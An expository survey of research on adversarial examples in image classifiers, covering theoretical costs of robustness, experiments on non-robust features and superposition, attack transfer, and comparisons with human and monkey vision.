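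If an attacker can change each feature by 0.25, the same classifier fails on almost every input. The attacker moves each feature against the sign of its weight. The damage therefore depends on the sizes of the weights, and errors in the weights no longer cancel. The noise makes the average weight about eight times as large as it should be. Averaging ten examples removes enough of the noise to make the classifier more than 99.9% accurate even under attack.

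When the noise is as large as it can be while one example still suffices for clean accuracy, the number of examples needed for robust accuracy grows as ε²√d, so quadrupling the number of features d doubles the number of examples. Schmidt and colleagues proved that no learning method can do much better. With too few examples, an attacker can subtract the best available estimate of θ from one class and add it to the other, which makes the two classes indistinguishable to any learner. The same change therefore works against every method, which is one possible reason adversarial examples transfer between networks.

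Photographs do not follow a Gaussian distribution, and in a slightly different model robust accuracy requires no extra training examples. If every feature is either +1 or −1, a classifier can undo any change smaller than 1 by rounding each feature to the nearer of the two values. One training example is then enough for robust accuracy as well as ordinary accuracy. MNIST digits are nearly black and white, and adding a similar step to the network greatly reduced the number of digits needed for robust training. The same step made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

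Experiments with images do show that robustness requires more data. On SVHN, which has more than 600,000 training images of house numbers, clean accuracy levelled off with far fewer images than robust accuracy did. Larger training sets have since improved robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, which is consistent with this result.

Bubeck and colleagues proved that a learner with unlimited computing time needs only a moderate number of examples to find a robust classifier. It can try every candidate classifier on the examples, and the number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. With 2ᵈ candidates, it needs on the order of d examples. The result assumes that a robust classifier exists and that the data follow a distribution from a limited family, such as those a neural network of fixed size can generate. The second assumption is plausible for photographs, since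 image generators produce convincing ones, but nobody has proved it.

### The cost in network size

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that a network needs many parameters to fit noisy data smoothly. They measure smoothness by the Lipschitz constant, which is low if the output changes slowly. If a model with p parameters fits n examples in d dimensions more closely than the noise in their labels should allow, its Lipschitz constant is at least about

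√(nd/p)

leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. For the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, nd is about 154 million. A network with 1.5 million parameters would therefore have a minimum Lipschitz constant about ten times as high as one with 154 million.

The proof starts with a single smooth function chosen independently of the data. In a space with concentration of measure, such a function is nearly constant over most inputs, so it has little chance of matching noisy labels. If its Lipschitz constant is L, it fits all n examples with probability at most about e^(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters can represent roughly eᵖ different functions, so one of them is likely to fit only if p is at least about nd/L², which gives the formula.

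About nd parameters are also enough, because a model can store every training image and build a smooth bump around each. Such a model only memorises, so meeting the law's minimum size does not guarantee robust accuracy on new images.

The theorem requires three things of the data and the model:

- The inputs must come from a distribution with strong concentration of measure, or from a mixture of such distributions. Bubeck and Sellke argue that this can hold even for data on a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than pixels, in which case the smaller number replaces d. Nobody has shown that photographs meet the condition.
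- The labels must contain noise that the model fits. Image collections do contain wrong and doubtful labels, but a program can stop training before the network memorises them, and the law then no longer applies.
- The parameters must not be extremely large, which is true of ordinary networks.

*A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops the first condition and finds that a number of parameters proportional to n, instead of nd, may be enough for some distributions.

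Bubeck and Sellke also roughly estimated how many parameters a robust network needs for real images, though they call the estimate highly speculative. For MNIST, they predicted 1 to 10 million. In experiments by Mądry and colleagues, robust accuracy rose sharply at about 200,000 parameters and was still rising at 3 million. For ImageNet, Bubeck and Sellke estimated 10 to 100 billion, which raised the possibility that existing networks lacked robustness simply because they were too small.

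The ImageNet estimate depends heavily on its inputs. It uses 14 million images, although the usual training set has 1.28 million, and assumes they vary in a few thousand dimensions. Bubeck and Sellke also cite a measurement of about 40 dimensions, which with 14 million images would give only about 560 million parameters. They give a reason why the relevant dimension could be higher, but the estimate is too uncertain to explain why today's networks are vulnerable.

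The most robust CIFAR-10 network does not meet the law's requirement either. It has 366 million weights, while nd for its synthetic training images is nearly a trillion. But the law may not apply, because the network processed most of those images only once or twice and had little chance to memorise errors in their labels.

### The cost in computing time

Finding a robust classifier may also take too much computation, even when one exists and the data are sufficient to identify it. Bubeck and colleagues proved this for a broad family of learning methods on a task they constructed. The two classes are far apart in a few hidden directions, and a classifier that used these directions would be robust. In most other respects, the inputs look like Gaussian noise. Along the hidden directions, the data also match the noise in their averages, variances and many similar statistics, so measuring those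 statistics does not reveal the directions. A simple linear rule separates the classes on unaltered inputs, but small changes to the inputs cause it to misclassify them.

The proof covers *statistical query* algorithms, which learn from averages over the data instead of from individual examples. Most common methods are of this type, including gradient-based training of neural networks. The number of queries such an algorithm needs to find a robust classifier for this task grows exponentially with the dimension. A follow-up paper, *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018), constructed a task that no efficient algorithm of any kind can learn robustly, provided that a standard cryptographic assumption holds.

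These tasks show that computing time can be an obstacle, but they were designed to hide the robust features. There is no evidence that the robust features of photographs are hidden in this way. The robustness of human vision suggests that a usable robust classifier exists for photographs, but does not show that a program could learn one efficiently from labelled images.

In November 2026, Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan proved in *Geometrically Constrained Learning I* that robustness adds little computing time in another setting, where inputs follow a standard Gaussian distribution and labels may be arbitrary. The goal is to do nearly as well as the most accurate classifier whose decision boundary stays away from most inputs, meaning that at most a share K·r of inputs lie within an ℓ2 distance r of that boundary. Earlier algorithms could match that classifier's accuracy but might return one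 that was not robust. The new algorithm returns a classifier that is nearly as accurate and nearly as robust.

The main difficulty is that finding the highest and lowest values of a complicated function near an input can take too long. The algorithm avoids this by learning a polynomial Q(x, a), where the extra variable a stands for distance. It requires that Q change at least as fast with a as with x, on average over the inputs. After some smoothing, Q(x, r) and Q(x, −r) serve as approximate upper and lower limits on the function's values within a distance r of x. Training keeps these limits close together for most inputs, so an attacker has little room to change the answer.

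When K·r is no larger than the allowed extra error ε, the running time is about d raised to the power K²/ε², apart from logarithmic factors in the exponent. This nearly matches the best known time for learning without robustness. Learning is still slow, because with K = 1 and ε = 0.1 the exponent is about 100, and 3,072 features would require roughly 10³⁴⁹ steps.

The result is consistent with the 2018 constructions because their inputs do not follow a standard Gaussian distribution. Photographs do not follow one either. Concentration of measure still applies to Gaussian data. In 3,072 dimensions, a typical input has a length of about 55, yet a flat boundary that divides the inputs equally lies within 0.67 of half of them. The algorithm can find a classifier almost as robust as the best one, but on such data even the best classifier is vulnerable to small changes.

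## Experiments on why networks have adversarial examples

Theorems can show what might cause adversarial examples, but not which cause affects a network trained on photographs. Since 2019 researchers have looked for the cause by changing the training images, the network or the attack and checking what happens to the adversarial examples. The main proposed causes are fragile patterns in the data, the way networks store information, and the size of the regions of image space that a network assigns to each class.

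### Training on images that look mislabelled

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, asked whether an adversarial change is meaningless noise or contains real information about the class it imitates. On CIFAR-10, with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, their main experiment ran as follows:

1. Train a standard network on the ordinary training images.
2. Pick a target class for every training image, either at random or by a fixed rule such as "the next class in the list".
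3. Alter each image slightly, until the network assigns it to the target class.
4. Label the altered image with the target class. A person still sees a dog, but the label now says "frog".
5. Train a new network from scratch on these images alone, and test it on unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

| Training images | CIFAR-10 test accuracy | Restricted ImageNet test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
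| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, random target classes | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, fixed target classes | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% on CIFAR-10 and about 11% on the nine classes of Restricted ImageNet. The fixed rule is the harder test because it labels every dog in the training set "frog". A network that learned only what people can see would therefore classify test dogs as frogs and score close to zero. The new network reached 43.7%, so it must have learned from the faint changes, and what it learned must also hold for unaltered photographs.

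Ilyas and colleagues call such patterns *non-robust features*. In a two-class problem with labels y = +1 and −1, a feature is a function f that turns an image into a number. The feature is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average, and non-robust if an attacker who stays within the budget can make that average negative. Standard training rewards any useful feature, whether or not a person can see it. The weak features in the theorem by Tsipras and colleagues are idealised non-robust features.

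This may also explain transfer. Two networks that learn from similar photographs will probably learn some of the same fragile patterns, so a change that flips those patterns fools both. To check this, the researchers trained five network designs on the fixed-rule images, which they had computed on a ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that had learned most from these images.

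In a second experiment, the team tried to remove the non-robust features from the data. For each training image, they altered an unrelated picture until the next-to-last layer of an adversarially trained network responded to it as it did to the training image. Ordinary training on the altered pictures produced a network with some robustness, which suggests that vulnerability depends partly on the data. But the effect is small at the usual budget of 8/255. When Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, robust accuracy was 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training. They found that the altered pictures still contain non-robust features.

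### Objections and adversarial examples without features

The online journal *Distill* published several replies in August 2019. One of them, *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019), pointed out that the random-label experiment leaves some visible information about the labels in the images. Suppose a robust feature is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attacker can shift it by 0.1. If half of the images labelled "cat" show dogs, the feature averages zero for that label. The attack then shifts the feature up by 0.1 in all of these images, and a network can learn from this small difference that high values mean "cat". Goh estimated that such leakage explains at least 23.5 of the 88 percentage points of accuracy in one random-label experiment. The fixed rule guards against this, because every image labelled "cat" would then show a dog, with a value near −0.9, and a network that relied on the feature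 would learn to label dogs as cats.

Eric Wallace suggested that the new network simply copies the old one through its labels. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, who made the original claim, replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019) that the result also holds when the new network has a different design, so it cannot be copying weights. If it copies features, those features must work on ordinary photographs, as they had originally claimed.

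In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) showed that some adversarial examples contain no such features. His attack pushes one network towards the wrong label while keeping ten others, trained from different random starts, on the correct one. The figures below are for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with target classes chosen by a fixed rule.

| Measurement | PGD | Nakkiran's attack |
|---|---|---|
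| Fools the attacked network | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| Fools a newly trained network | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| New network trained on the relabelled images: accuracy on correct labels | 23.7% | 2.5% |
| Same network: agreement with the shifted labels | 40.4% | 75.9% |

The two attacks fool the attacked network about equally often, but Nakkiran's changes do not transfer, and a new network trained on them learns nothing about the classes. The PGD column also qualifies the original result, because the new network in this run followed the visible content more often than the faint patterns. With an ℓ2 budget of 2.5 the order reversed, with 33.2% of predictions matching the correct labels and 27.3% matching the shifted ones. How much a new network follows non-robust features rather than visible ones therefore depends on the attack.

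Nakkiran also built a task in which the data have no fragile direction. Each image is all black or all white, with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A linear rule resists any change of up to 0.9 per pixel value. A ResNet-18 trained on 10,000 of these images until it had memorised the wrong labels misclassified almost every test image after a change of 0.01. The same network was robust if training stopped after one pass through the data.

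Engstrom and colleagues accepted these results and said they had never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features. They argued that removing a network's errors would not eliminate adversarial examples, because the useful but fragile patterns would remain. They added that Nakkiran's attack fits their account of transfer, since the changes that a network learns nothing from also do not transfer to other networks.

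Crawford and colleagues tried to measure how common each kind is. They trained four more copies of the attacked network and compared their answers for each image before and after the attack. If those answers hardly change, the attack exploits a quirk of one network, which the team calls a bug. Against a standard network, a sizeable share of small-budget attacks exploited bugs, while larger-budget attacks mostly changed features that all the copies use. An adversarially trained network resisted bugs well, and on CIFAR-10 the attacker needed a budget of about 32/255 to change the shared features.

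Random changes to an image also undo bugs more easily. At 16/255, 95.1% of ordinary PGD images kept the attacker's label after random flips, crops, small rotations and colour shifts. Of the images deliberately made non-transferable, only 3.9% kept it, and 85.7% went back to the correct label. This may be part of the reason cropping so easily undid the smallest adversarial changes in 2015.

Some later work supports the idea that non-robust features are useful and invisible to people. Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026), in *Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy*, reversed adversarial training so that face-recognition networks favoured these features. An attack that reconstructs faces from a trained network then produced a recognisable identity 6.5% of the time instead of 84%. The networks were more accurate than those with competing privacy defences, and more vulnerable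 to adversarial examples. But non-robust features do not always help. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies unaltered test images on which robust models do better than standard ones, and cites a 2023 argument that non-robust features are useful only in supervised training, where every image has a label.

### Superposition

Another explanation, which researchers tested in 2025, is that the weakness comes from how a network stores what it has learned. In this explanation, a feature is a direction in the space of the numbers that a layer produces, and the layer's response along that direction shows how strongly the feature is present. A layer that produces 500 numbers can have at most 500 directions at right angles to one another. If most features are absent from most images, the network can store many more than 500 features by letting their directions overlap a little, which researchers call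 *superposition*. This overlap causes interference, which means that activating one feature slightly changes the readings of others.

Suppose a "wheel" feature overlaps by 0.1 with each of 100 unrelated features. An ordinary photograph activates two or three of these at full strength, which adds at most 0.3 to the "wheel" reading. The network can learn to ignore readings that low. An attacker who raises all 100 features by 0.05 adds 0.5 to the reading (100 × 0.05 × 0.1). As in the linear explanation of Goodfellow and colleagues, many small contributions add up because the attacker aligns them.

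In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) trained small networks to compress 100 features into 20 numbers and then reconstruct them. When the features were rarer in the training data, the networks stored more of them and became more vulnerable to adversarial examples, except for a dip in vulnerability at the point where the networks arranged features in opposite pairs. Adversarial training made the networks less vulnerable and also reduced the number of features stored per dimension.

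Nobody can yet set the amount of superposition in a full-size image classifier, so Gorton and Lewis could test only how adversarial training affects superposition in a ResNet-18 for ImageNet. They measured superposition indirectly, by training a second network, a *sparse autoencoder*, to rebuild a layer's output from a few active features. The output of more robust networks was easier to rebuild, which suggests less superposition. In a standard network, PGD raised the number of active features in the last stage from 126 to 351. Interference would produce such an increase, but unusual inputs that aren't adversarial might also produce one.

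Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, controlled the overlap directly by narrowing one layer. In small networks with as many dimensions as classes, the class directions were at right angles, and 1,000 attacks at each budget found no adversarial examples. With fewer dimensions the attacks succeeded, and the changes PGD found closely matched those the researchers calculated from the overlaps. When the inputs were unrelated to one another, each network arranged its features differently, and attacks transferred between networks 5% of the time. When strong correlations in the inputs forced all the networks into the same arrangement, attacks transferred 98% of the time.

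The team then trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 photographs, with a narrow layer just before the class scores. An attack that makes the model classify a truck as a car also shifts the scores for other classes, for example lowering "horse" and raising "ship". When the layer had two dimensions for the ten classes, the overlaps between class directions predicted these shifts with a correlation of 0.89. With ten dimensions, the correlation fell to 0.16, yet attacks still succeeded. Overlap in this layer therefore affects how an attack changes the scores, but removing most of it does not remove the adversarial examples. Interference in earlier layers could still cause them. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary.

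Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, proposed a link between superposition and non-robust features. He gave small networks 30 strong features and 70 faint ones. The adversarially trained networks dropped exactly the 70 faint features, so they had fewer features to store and less superposition. The design made this outcome likely, because the attacker's budget was at least roughly five times the size of a faint feature. The experiment shows that the two explanations can fit together, but not that they do in a network trained on photographs.

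### How much of image space a class fills

Salvatore and colleagues studied class regions, defining a class region as all the images to which a network gives that class a probability above 90%, including images unlike any photograph. To sample the region for "cat", they started from an image of random noise and repeatedly changed it in the direction that raised the probability of "cat", until that probability passed 90%.

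They then measure how many directions the samples vary in, using the *participation ratio*

(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

where each λ is the variance of the samples along one of a set of perpendicular directions. If the samples vary equally in three directions and in no others, the ratio is 3. If the three variances are 10, 1 and 1, it is 144/102, or 1.4, because one direction dominates.

For a standard CIFAR-10 network, the ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, and the samples look like noise to a person. For the real photographs in a class, the ratio was about 10, and a method based on distances between neighbouring images gave about 20. For a standard ImageNet network, the ratio was above 130,000 out of a possible 150,528, compared with about 20 for photographs.

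To show why this might matter, Salvatore and colleagues model a class region as an ellipsoid, a stretched ball, that has width in d of the D dimensions of image space. Its centre and the starting image are both random. The expected squared distance between the starting image and the ellipsoid is about

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

where R is the ellipsoid's effective radius. The squared difference between two random numbers from 0 to 1 averages 1/6. In each of the D − d directions where the ellipsoid has no width, the image has to cover the whole difference, which gives the first term. In the other d directions, it only has to reach the surface, which gives the second. As d rises from near zero to 3,072, the squared distance falls from about 500 to about 50.

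A squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, while an ℓ∞ change of 8/255 has an ℓ2 length of at most 1.74. The model explains why a region with more dimensions is closer, but the region is still too far away for an attacker to reach with a change of this size.

Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, robust accuracy was lower where the dimension was higher. The most robust networks had a ratio of about 250, still about 25 times that of photographs. The starting noise was also farther from the class regions of robust networks. These results match the prediction, but they do not show that high dimension causes vulnerability, because nobody changed the dimension while holding everything else fixed. The robust networks were also trained differently from the standard one, and that training could have increased robustness and reduced the dimension separately.

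Part of the correlation may also restate the fact that standard networks are easy to fool. If a network is 95% confident about an image, any small enough change leaves it above 90%, so the region has some width in all 3,072 directions, even for a robust network. The ratio measures how the samples spread, which depends on how they were found. When a tiny change is enough to turn noise into a "cat", the samples stay almost as varied as the noise they started from. A robust network requires a much larger change, which can erase more of the noise. A result for CLIP, a model that matches images with text, supports this doubt, since its regions had about the same dimension for "a photo of a bedroom" as for a string of random letters.

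A more direct test would be to train networks to have low-dimensional class regions without using adversarial examples, and then attack them. Salvatore and colleagues argue that other training methods could reduce the dimension, but the 18 networks they studied had not been trained for that purpose.

### Transfer as a test of the explanations

Adversarial examples transfer less reliably than early accounts suggested. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, compared many attacks computed on a ResNet-50 with perturbations limited to 16/255. A basic iterative attack fooled the ResNet-50 itself on 99.6% of images, VGG-16, a similar network, on 36.5%, and a vision transformer on only 7.5%. An attack designed for transfer raised the rates to 84.6% on VGG-16 and 46.3% on the vision transformer. Much of the basic attack's perturbation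 evidently exploits weaknesses specific to one network, as Nakkiran's results would suggest.

Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, compared attacks computed on robust networks with attacks computed on standard ones. They used four small network designs to create the adversarial examples and eight larger ones as targets, each in a standard and an adversarially trained version. They measured transfer by the targets' average accuracy on 2,000 altered ImageNet photographs, so lower accuracy means better transfer.

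| Attack computed on | Robust targets | Standard targets |
|---|---|---|
| Standard networks | 48.09% | 32.88% |
| Robust networks | 13.16% | 26.58% |

Attacks computed on robust networks transferred better than those computed on standard networks, by 35 percentage points for robust targets but only 6 for standard ones. These differences may not be the same at smaller budgets or with other attacks, because the table covers a single attack method and a budget of 16/255, four times the usual one for ImageNet.

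This result is hard to explain with the simplest version of the non-robust-feature account, in which attacks transfer because networks share fragile patterns. Robust networks rely less on those patterns, so one might expect attacks on them to transfer worse. The result makes sense if attacks can transfer through any shared feature. A robust network has few bugs to exploit, as Crawford and colleagues found, so the attacker has to change patterns that other networks also use. Superposition could explain the result in a similar way if adversarial training makes networks arrange their features more similarly, but Awad and colleagues did not measure this. The dimension of class regions predicts that a standard network is easy to fool, but not which other networks the same change will fool.

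The explanations are compatible in other respects too. A pattern can be predictive in the data, faint enough for an attacker to flip, and stored in a direction that overlaps with others. Wrong labels can add weaknesses specific to one network. Large class regions could result from all of these. The main disagreement is over where the fragility comes from. Ilyas and colleagues attribute it to the relation between the data and the attacker's budget, whereas Stevinson and colleagues hold that the same feature can be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on how each stores it.

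These explanations also imply different losses of accuracy. A network that gives up useful non-robust features loses real evidence. However, Ilyas and colleagues describe a task where standard training finds a fragile classifier and adversarial training finds one that is perfectly accurate and robust. If superposition is the main cause, Gorton and Lewis expect an unavoidable trade-off, because a network that stores features with less overlap has room for fewer of them. Larger networks should then lose less accuracy. But on ImageNet, a larger vision transformer gained almost nothing without more images, so a lack of room was not the main limit there. If the cause is that class regions extend far beyond anything a camera could record, a network could in principle shrink them without misclassifying any photographs.

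## Comparisons with human vision

People recognise objects accurately, and image changes that make a standard network fail on every image hardly affect human recognition. This suggests that a classifier could be both accurate and robust. But the comparison favours people, because an attacker can compute a network's gradient and not a brain's. People have only faced changes computed on other systems, and networks also resist many attacks of that kind. Researchers who test people therefore look for changes that are likely to transfer to them.

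Human judgement also bears on whether the benchmarks are fair, since they assume that no change within the budget alters what a picture shows.

### Briefly shown images

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) attacked ten networks at once, because a change that fools many networks is more likely to fool another. They blurred the networks' input towards the edges to imitate the eye. They allowed each pixel value to change by up to 32/255, eight times the usual limit for ImageNet, which makes the changes visible. Thirty-eight people saw each picture for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a burst of random patterns, and then chose between two classes (cat or dog, spider or snake, or broccoli or cabbage).

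An altered picture might cause errors simply because it is less clear. To control for this, the researchers turned each change upside down before adding it to the photograph, which kept the amount of change the same but broke its alignment with the picture. The flipped changes fooled two test networks on no more than 1.5% of images. People made more mistakes when the change was the right way up, with lower accuracy than for the flipped change in 61 of 91 combinations of person and task.

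In a further test, people had to choose between two wrong labels for an altered image, such as "cat" or "dog" for an aeroplane. They chose the attacker's label more than half the time in all three tasks. Loss of picture quality alone would not favour one wrong answer over the other.

*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment with the same design and the same number of people in each task. It reports a modest increase in errors over the flipped control, of 4 to 9 percentage points. The attacks on the two test networks succeeded 57% to 89% of the time.

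People with no time limit generally still recognised the original object. Elsayed and colleagues offer two possible explanations. The brain has many feedback connections, which the networks they attacked lack, and these may make people more robust when they have time to look. Or people may still be vulnerable, but to changes that attacks on networks without feedback do not find. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations, and only the first would make human vision a useful model for robust classifiers.

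### Subtle changes without a time limit

Veerabadran and colleagues used smaller changes, of 2 to 16 steps on the 0–255 scale, and let people look for as long as they liked. In their most informative experiment, 389 people compared two altered copies of the same photograph. Both copies might show an omelette, one altered to make networks label it a cat and the other a truck. In some rounds people had to pick the more cat-like copy, and in others the more truck-like one. Someone who always preferred the sharper copy would pick it both times and be right half the time.

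At the smallest budget, people agreed with the attacker on 52% of trials, 2 percentage points above chance. A network not used to compute the changes agreed on 85.3%, 35 points above chance. Across all budgets, the average effect on people was 5 to 7 points. The effect on people is a bias in a forced comparison, not a misclassification. When asked what a single altered picture showed, people made few errors even at 16/255.

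Asking people to choose from a short list of labels can exaggerate how similarly people and networks classify images. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2019) reports that people can predict how a network will label many kinds of adversarial image, including some that look like television static. A reply, *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020), found that people's choices agreed only weakly with the network's labels, and that agreement varied widely between people and between images. People seemed to use the short list of answers and superficial features such as colour to make educated guesses. When the experimenters controlled for such factors, agreement dropped to near chance.

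### Images made with robust networks

Image changes computed on robust networks affect how people classify images far more than changes computed on standard networks. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) showed 119 people pictures for 200 milliseconds each and asked them to choose among nine kinds of animal. They computed the changes on a standard ResNet-50 and on adversarially trained versions, with ℓ2 budgets of up to 30.

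Image changes generated with the standard network had almost no effect on people's answers. When the changes came from a network trained at a budget of 3, about 90% of answers no longer matched the original class at the largest image-change budget. When the changes targeted a particular class, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Blending in a photograph of the target class within the same budget did not lead people to choose that class. Viewing times between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference, so the effect does not depend on an especially short glimpse.

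These changes are much larger than those in the benchmarks. Spread evenly, an ℓ2 budget of 30 moves each pixel value by about 20 steps, whereas the usual ImageNet budget allows four. Random noise with the same ℓ2 norm does not stop people from recognising objects. But a changed picture counts as an adversarial example only if the person who answers "dog" is mistaken, and the experiment does not show whether they are mistaken or correctly describing a picture that now shows a dog.

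Gaziv and colleagues also tested a second robust network, trained separately from the one they attacked. Image changes typically had to be about twice as large to disrupt people as much as they disrupted this network. People had a far smaller advantage over a robust network than over a standard one.

Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*, came closer to a white-box attack on a brain. They recorded from 21 sites in a monkey's inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of the visual pathway for object recognition. Over six days they repeatedly fitted a network to the recordings, attacked that network and showed the resulting images to the monkey. Relative to their normal variation, the sites were about ten times less sensitive to the adversarial changes than units in a standard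 ResNet-50, but slightly more sensitive than units in two robust networks. Because the fitted network was an imperfect copy of the sites, a better attack could only raise the estimate of the monkey's sensitivity.

The recordings weaken the argument from human vision, although they do not show that the monkey would have mistaken one object for another, since the brain may combine signals from many sites in a way that cancels the disturbance. People show that a system can recognise objects accurately while resisting small changes computed on artificial neural networks, but nobody knows how they would fare against an attacker with full access to their brains.

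### Benchmark images that no longer show their label

If a change within the perturbation budget makes an image of a cat look convincingly like a bird, the benchmark still counts "bird" as an error. Bartoldson and colleagues tried to find out how often this happens. Under AutoAttack, their record CIFAR-10 model misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of their team and the language model GPT-4 labelled the altered images and rated their confidence as low or high. The researchers called an image valid if at least two of the four labelled it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence.

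By this rule, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of those, the network and most of the people gave the same wrong label, and the others showed no clear object. The team then calculated accuracy with and without the invalid images:

| | All 10,000 images | 9,273 valid images |
|---|---|---|
| Best model | 73.71% | 79.49% |
| Average person (estimate) | 90.46% | 96.46% |

The estimates of human accuracy assume that people would correctly label every altered image that the model got right. The 90.46% estimate is close to the plateau that the team's scaling law predicts for adversarial training.

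Invalid images account for 28% of the model's failures, so the benchmark understates the model's accuracy. Removing them raises the scores of both the model and people by about 6 percentage points, so the gap between them stays at about 17 points. Most of the model's failures are on images that still show the right object.

The exact figures are uncertain for several reasons:

- Three raters from one research team are too few to represent people in general.
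- The same answers determine which images are valid and how well people score on them, which raises the human score on valid images.
- People did about 25% worse on the altered images than on the originals. This implies that they also mislabelled more than a tenth of the originals, so perhaps a third of the human errors had nothing to do with the attack.
- The attack targeted the network and not the raters. The 90.46% is therefore not the robust accuracy of people, as Bartoldson and colleagues point out, and an attack on another model would produce a different set of invalid images.

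The usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 is not imperceptible, though it is often described that way. In a test described in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), people could tell that an image had been altered at this budget more than 80% of the time. A noticeable change makes an image invalid only if people see a different object in it.

The inventor of a defence can also use invalid images to excuse its failures. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) reports that Fort showed a lecture audience two images that had defeated a version of his "Ensemble everything everywhere" defence. Choosing from a short list of classes, the audience agreed with the model that a house was a road and the sea was a mountain. Fort concludes that some successful attacks at 8/255 change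 what people see. Two selected images cannot show how often this happens, so they are weak evidence of how robust the defence is.

Yang and colleagues argue that CIFAR-10 classes are well separated, based on distances between existing photographs. Invalid images also complicate this argument, because if the raters were right, an image that people see as a bird can lie within 0.031 of a photograph of a cat.

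### Models that ignore changes they should notice

Adversarial training can also produce invalid images, which no longer match their labels. In one example from Bartoldson and colleagues, the ten-step attack used in training turned a horse into something that could pass for a dog, while the label remained "horse". A network trained on such images learns to ignore changes that alter what the image shows.

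Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, call this excessive invariance. It is the reverse of an ordinary adversarial example, because the true class changes and the model's answer stays the same. Whether this can happen depends on the smallest change that gives an image x of class y a different true class:

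ε*(x) = min{‖Δ‖ : x + Δ truly belongs to a class other than y}

The smallest change that alters the true class of an image x has size ε*(x). A model that resists every change up to a budget above ε*(x) will give the old label to some images that now belong to another class. With a budget below ε*(x), the model may still fail on larger changes that don't alter the class. No single budget avoids both errors if some harmless changes are larger than some that alter the class. On one ImageNet photograph, an ℓ2 change of 19 was enough to replace a goldfinch with a pineapple, while random noise of the same size was imperceptible. Constructing a distance that always respects the true classes is provably as hard as solving the classification task itself.

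One experiment tested whether small changes to an image of a handwritten digit could make people see a different digit. For each image, a program found the closest training image of a different digit, allowing for small shifts and rotations, and altered the original to look more like it, within a limit on how much each pixel could change. One researcher also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people labelled the results, and a change counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on the same new digit. With a limit of 0.4 per pixel (an ℓ∞ budget of 0.4), the program succeeded on 37% of images and the researcher on 88%.

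One network was proven to label at least 87% of test digits correctly under any change of up to 0.4. On the program's 100 images, it gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people on only 63%. On the handmade images, it agreed with people on 12%. The proof correctly guaranteed that the network's label would stay the same, but in many cases the change to the image had also changed the correct label.

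Robust networks made this error more often than an undefended one. Among the program's successful images at a budget of 0.3, the undefended network's labels matched people's on 33%, and an adversarially trained network's matched on none. Networks trained with larger budgets did worse. Clean accuracy does not reflect this weakness, because the ordinary test set contains hardly any such images.

A budget of 0.4 is extreme even for these digits, since it is more than half the distance between the closest training digits with different labels. The usual CIFAR-10 budget is much smaller relative to the distances between photographs, and Bartoldson and colleagues found only about 7% of test images invalid. But Tramèr and colleagues warn that models trained to resist changes of 32/255 on CIFAR-10 may already be too invariant, since changes of that size can turn one class into another. *A New Kind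 of Adversarial Example* (2026) considers still larger changes that leave a model's label the same, and calls it an open question whether robustness to small changes helps with these larger ones.

### How robust models categorise unfamiliar images

Adversarial training controls a model's answers only close to the training images. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested whether robust models agree with people on images farther away. They took four robust ImageNet models and used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two of the models confidently disagreed. For example, one model might label a picture "lion" and the other "race car". Ten people from a group of sixty then chose between the two labels for each picture, with no time limit.

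When pictures were designed to make two models disagree, each model agreed with people between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time, which is no better than guessing. A person's choice matched the majority choice of the other people who judged the same picture 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. Even when all ten people agreed, the models matched them only about half the time.

Part of this result follows from the design, because the two models always gave opposite answers. Exactly one of them matched each person's choice, so their average had to be 50%. But one model could have matched people's choices much more often than the others. In a simulation by Reznik and colleagues, a model that categorised as people do would have scored 85.5% to 87.9%. The result therefore shows that none of the four models is close to human categorisation, but it doesn't show that they would do no better than guessing on other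 pictures.

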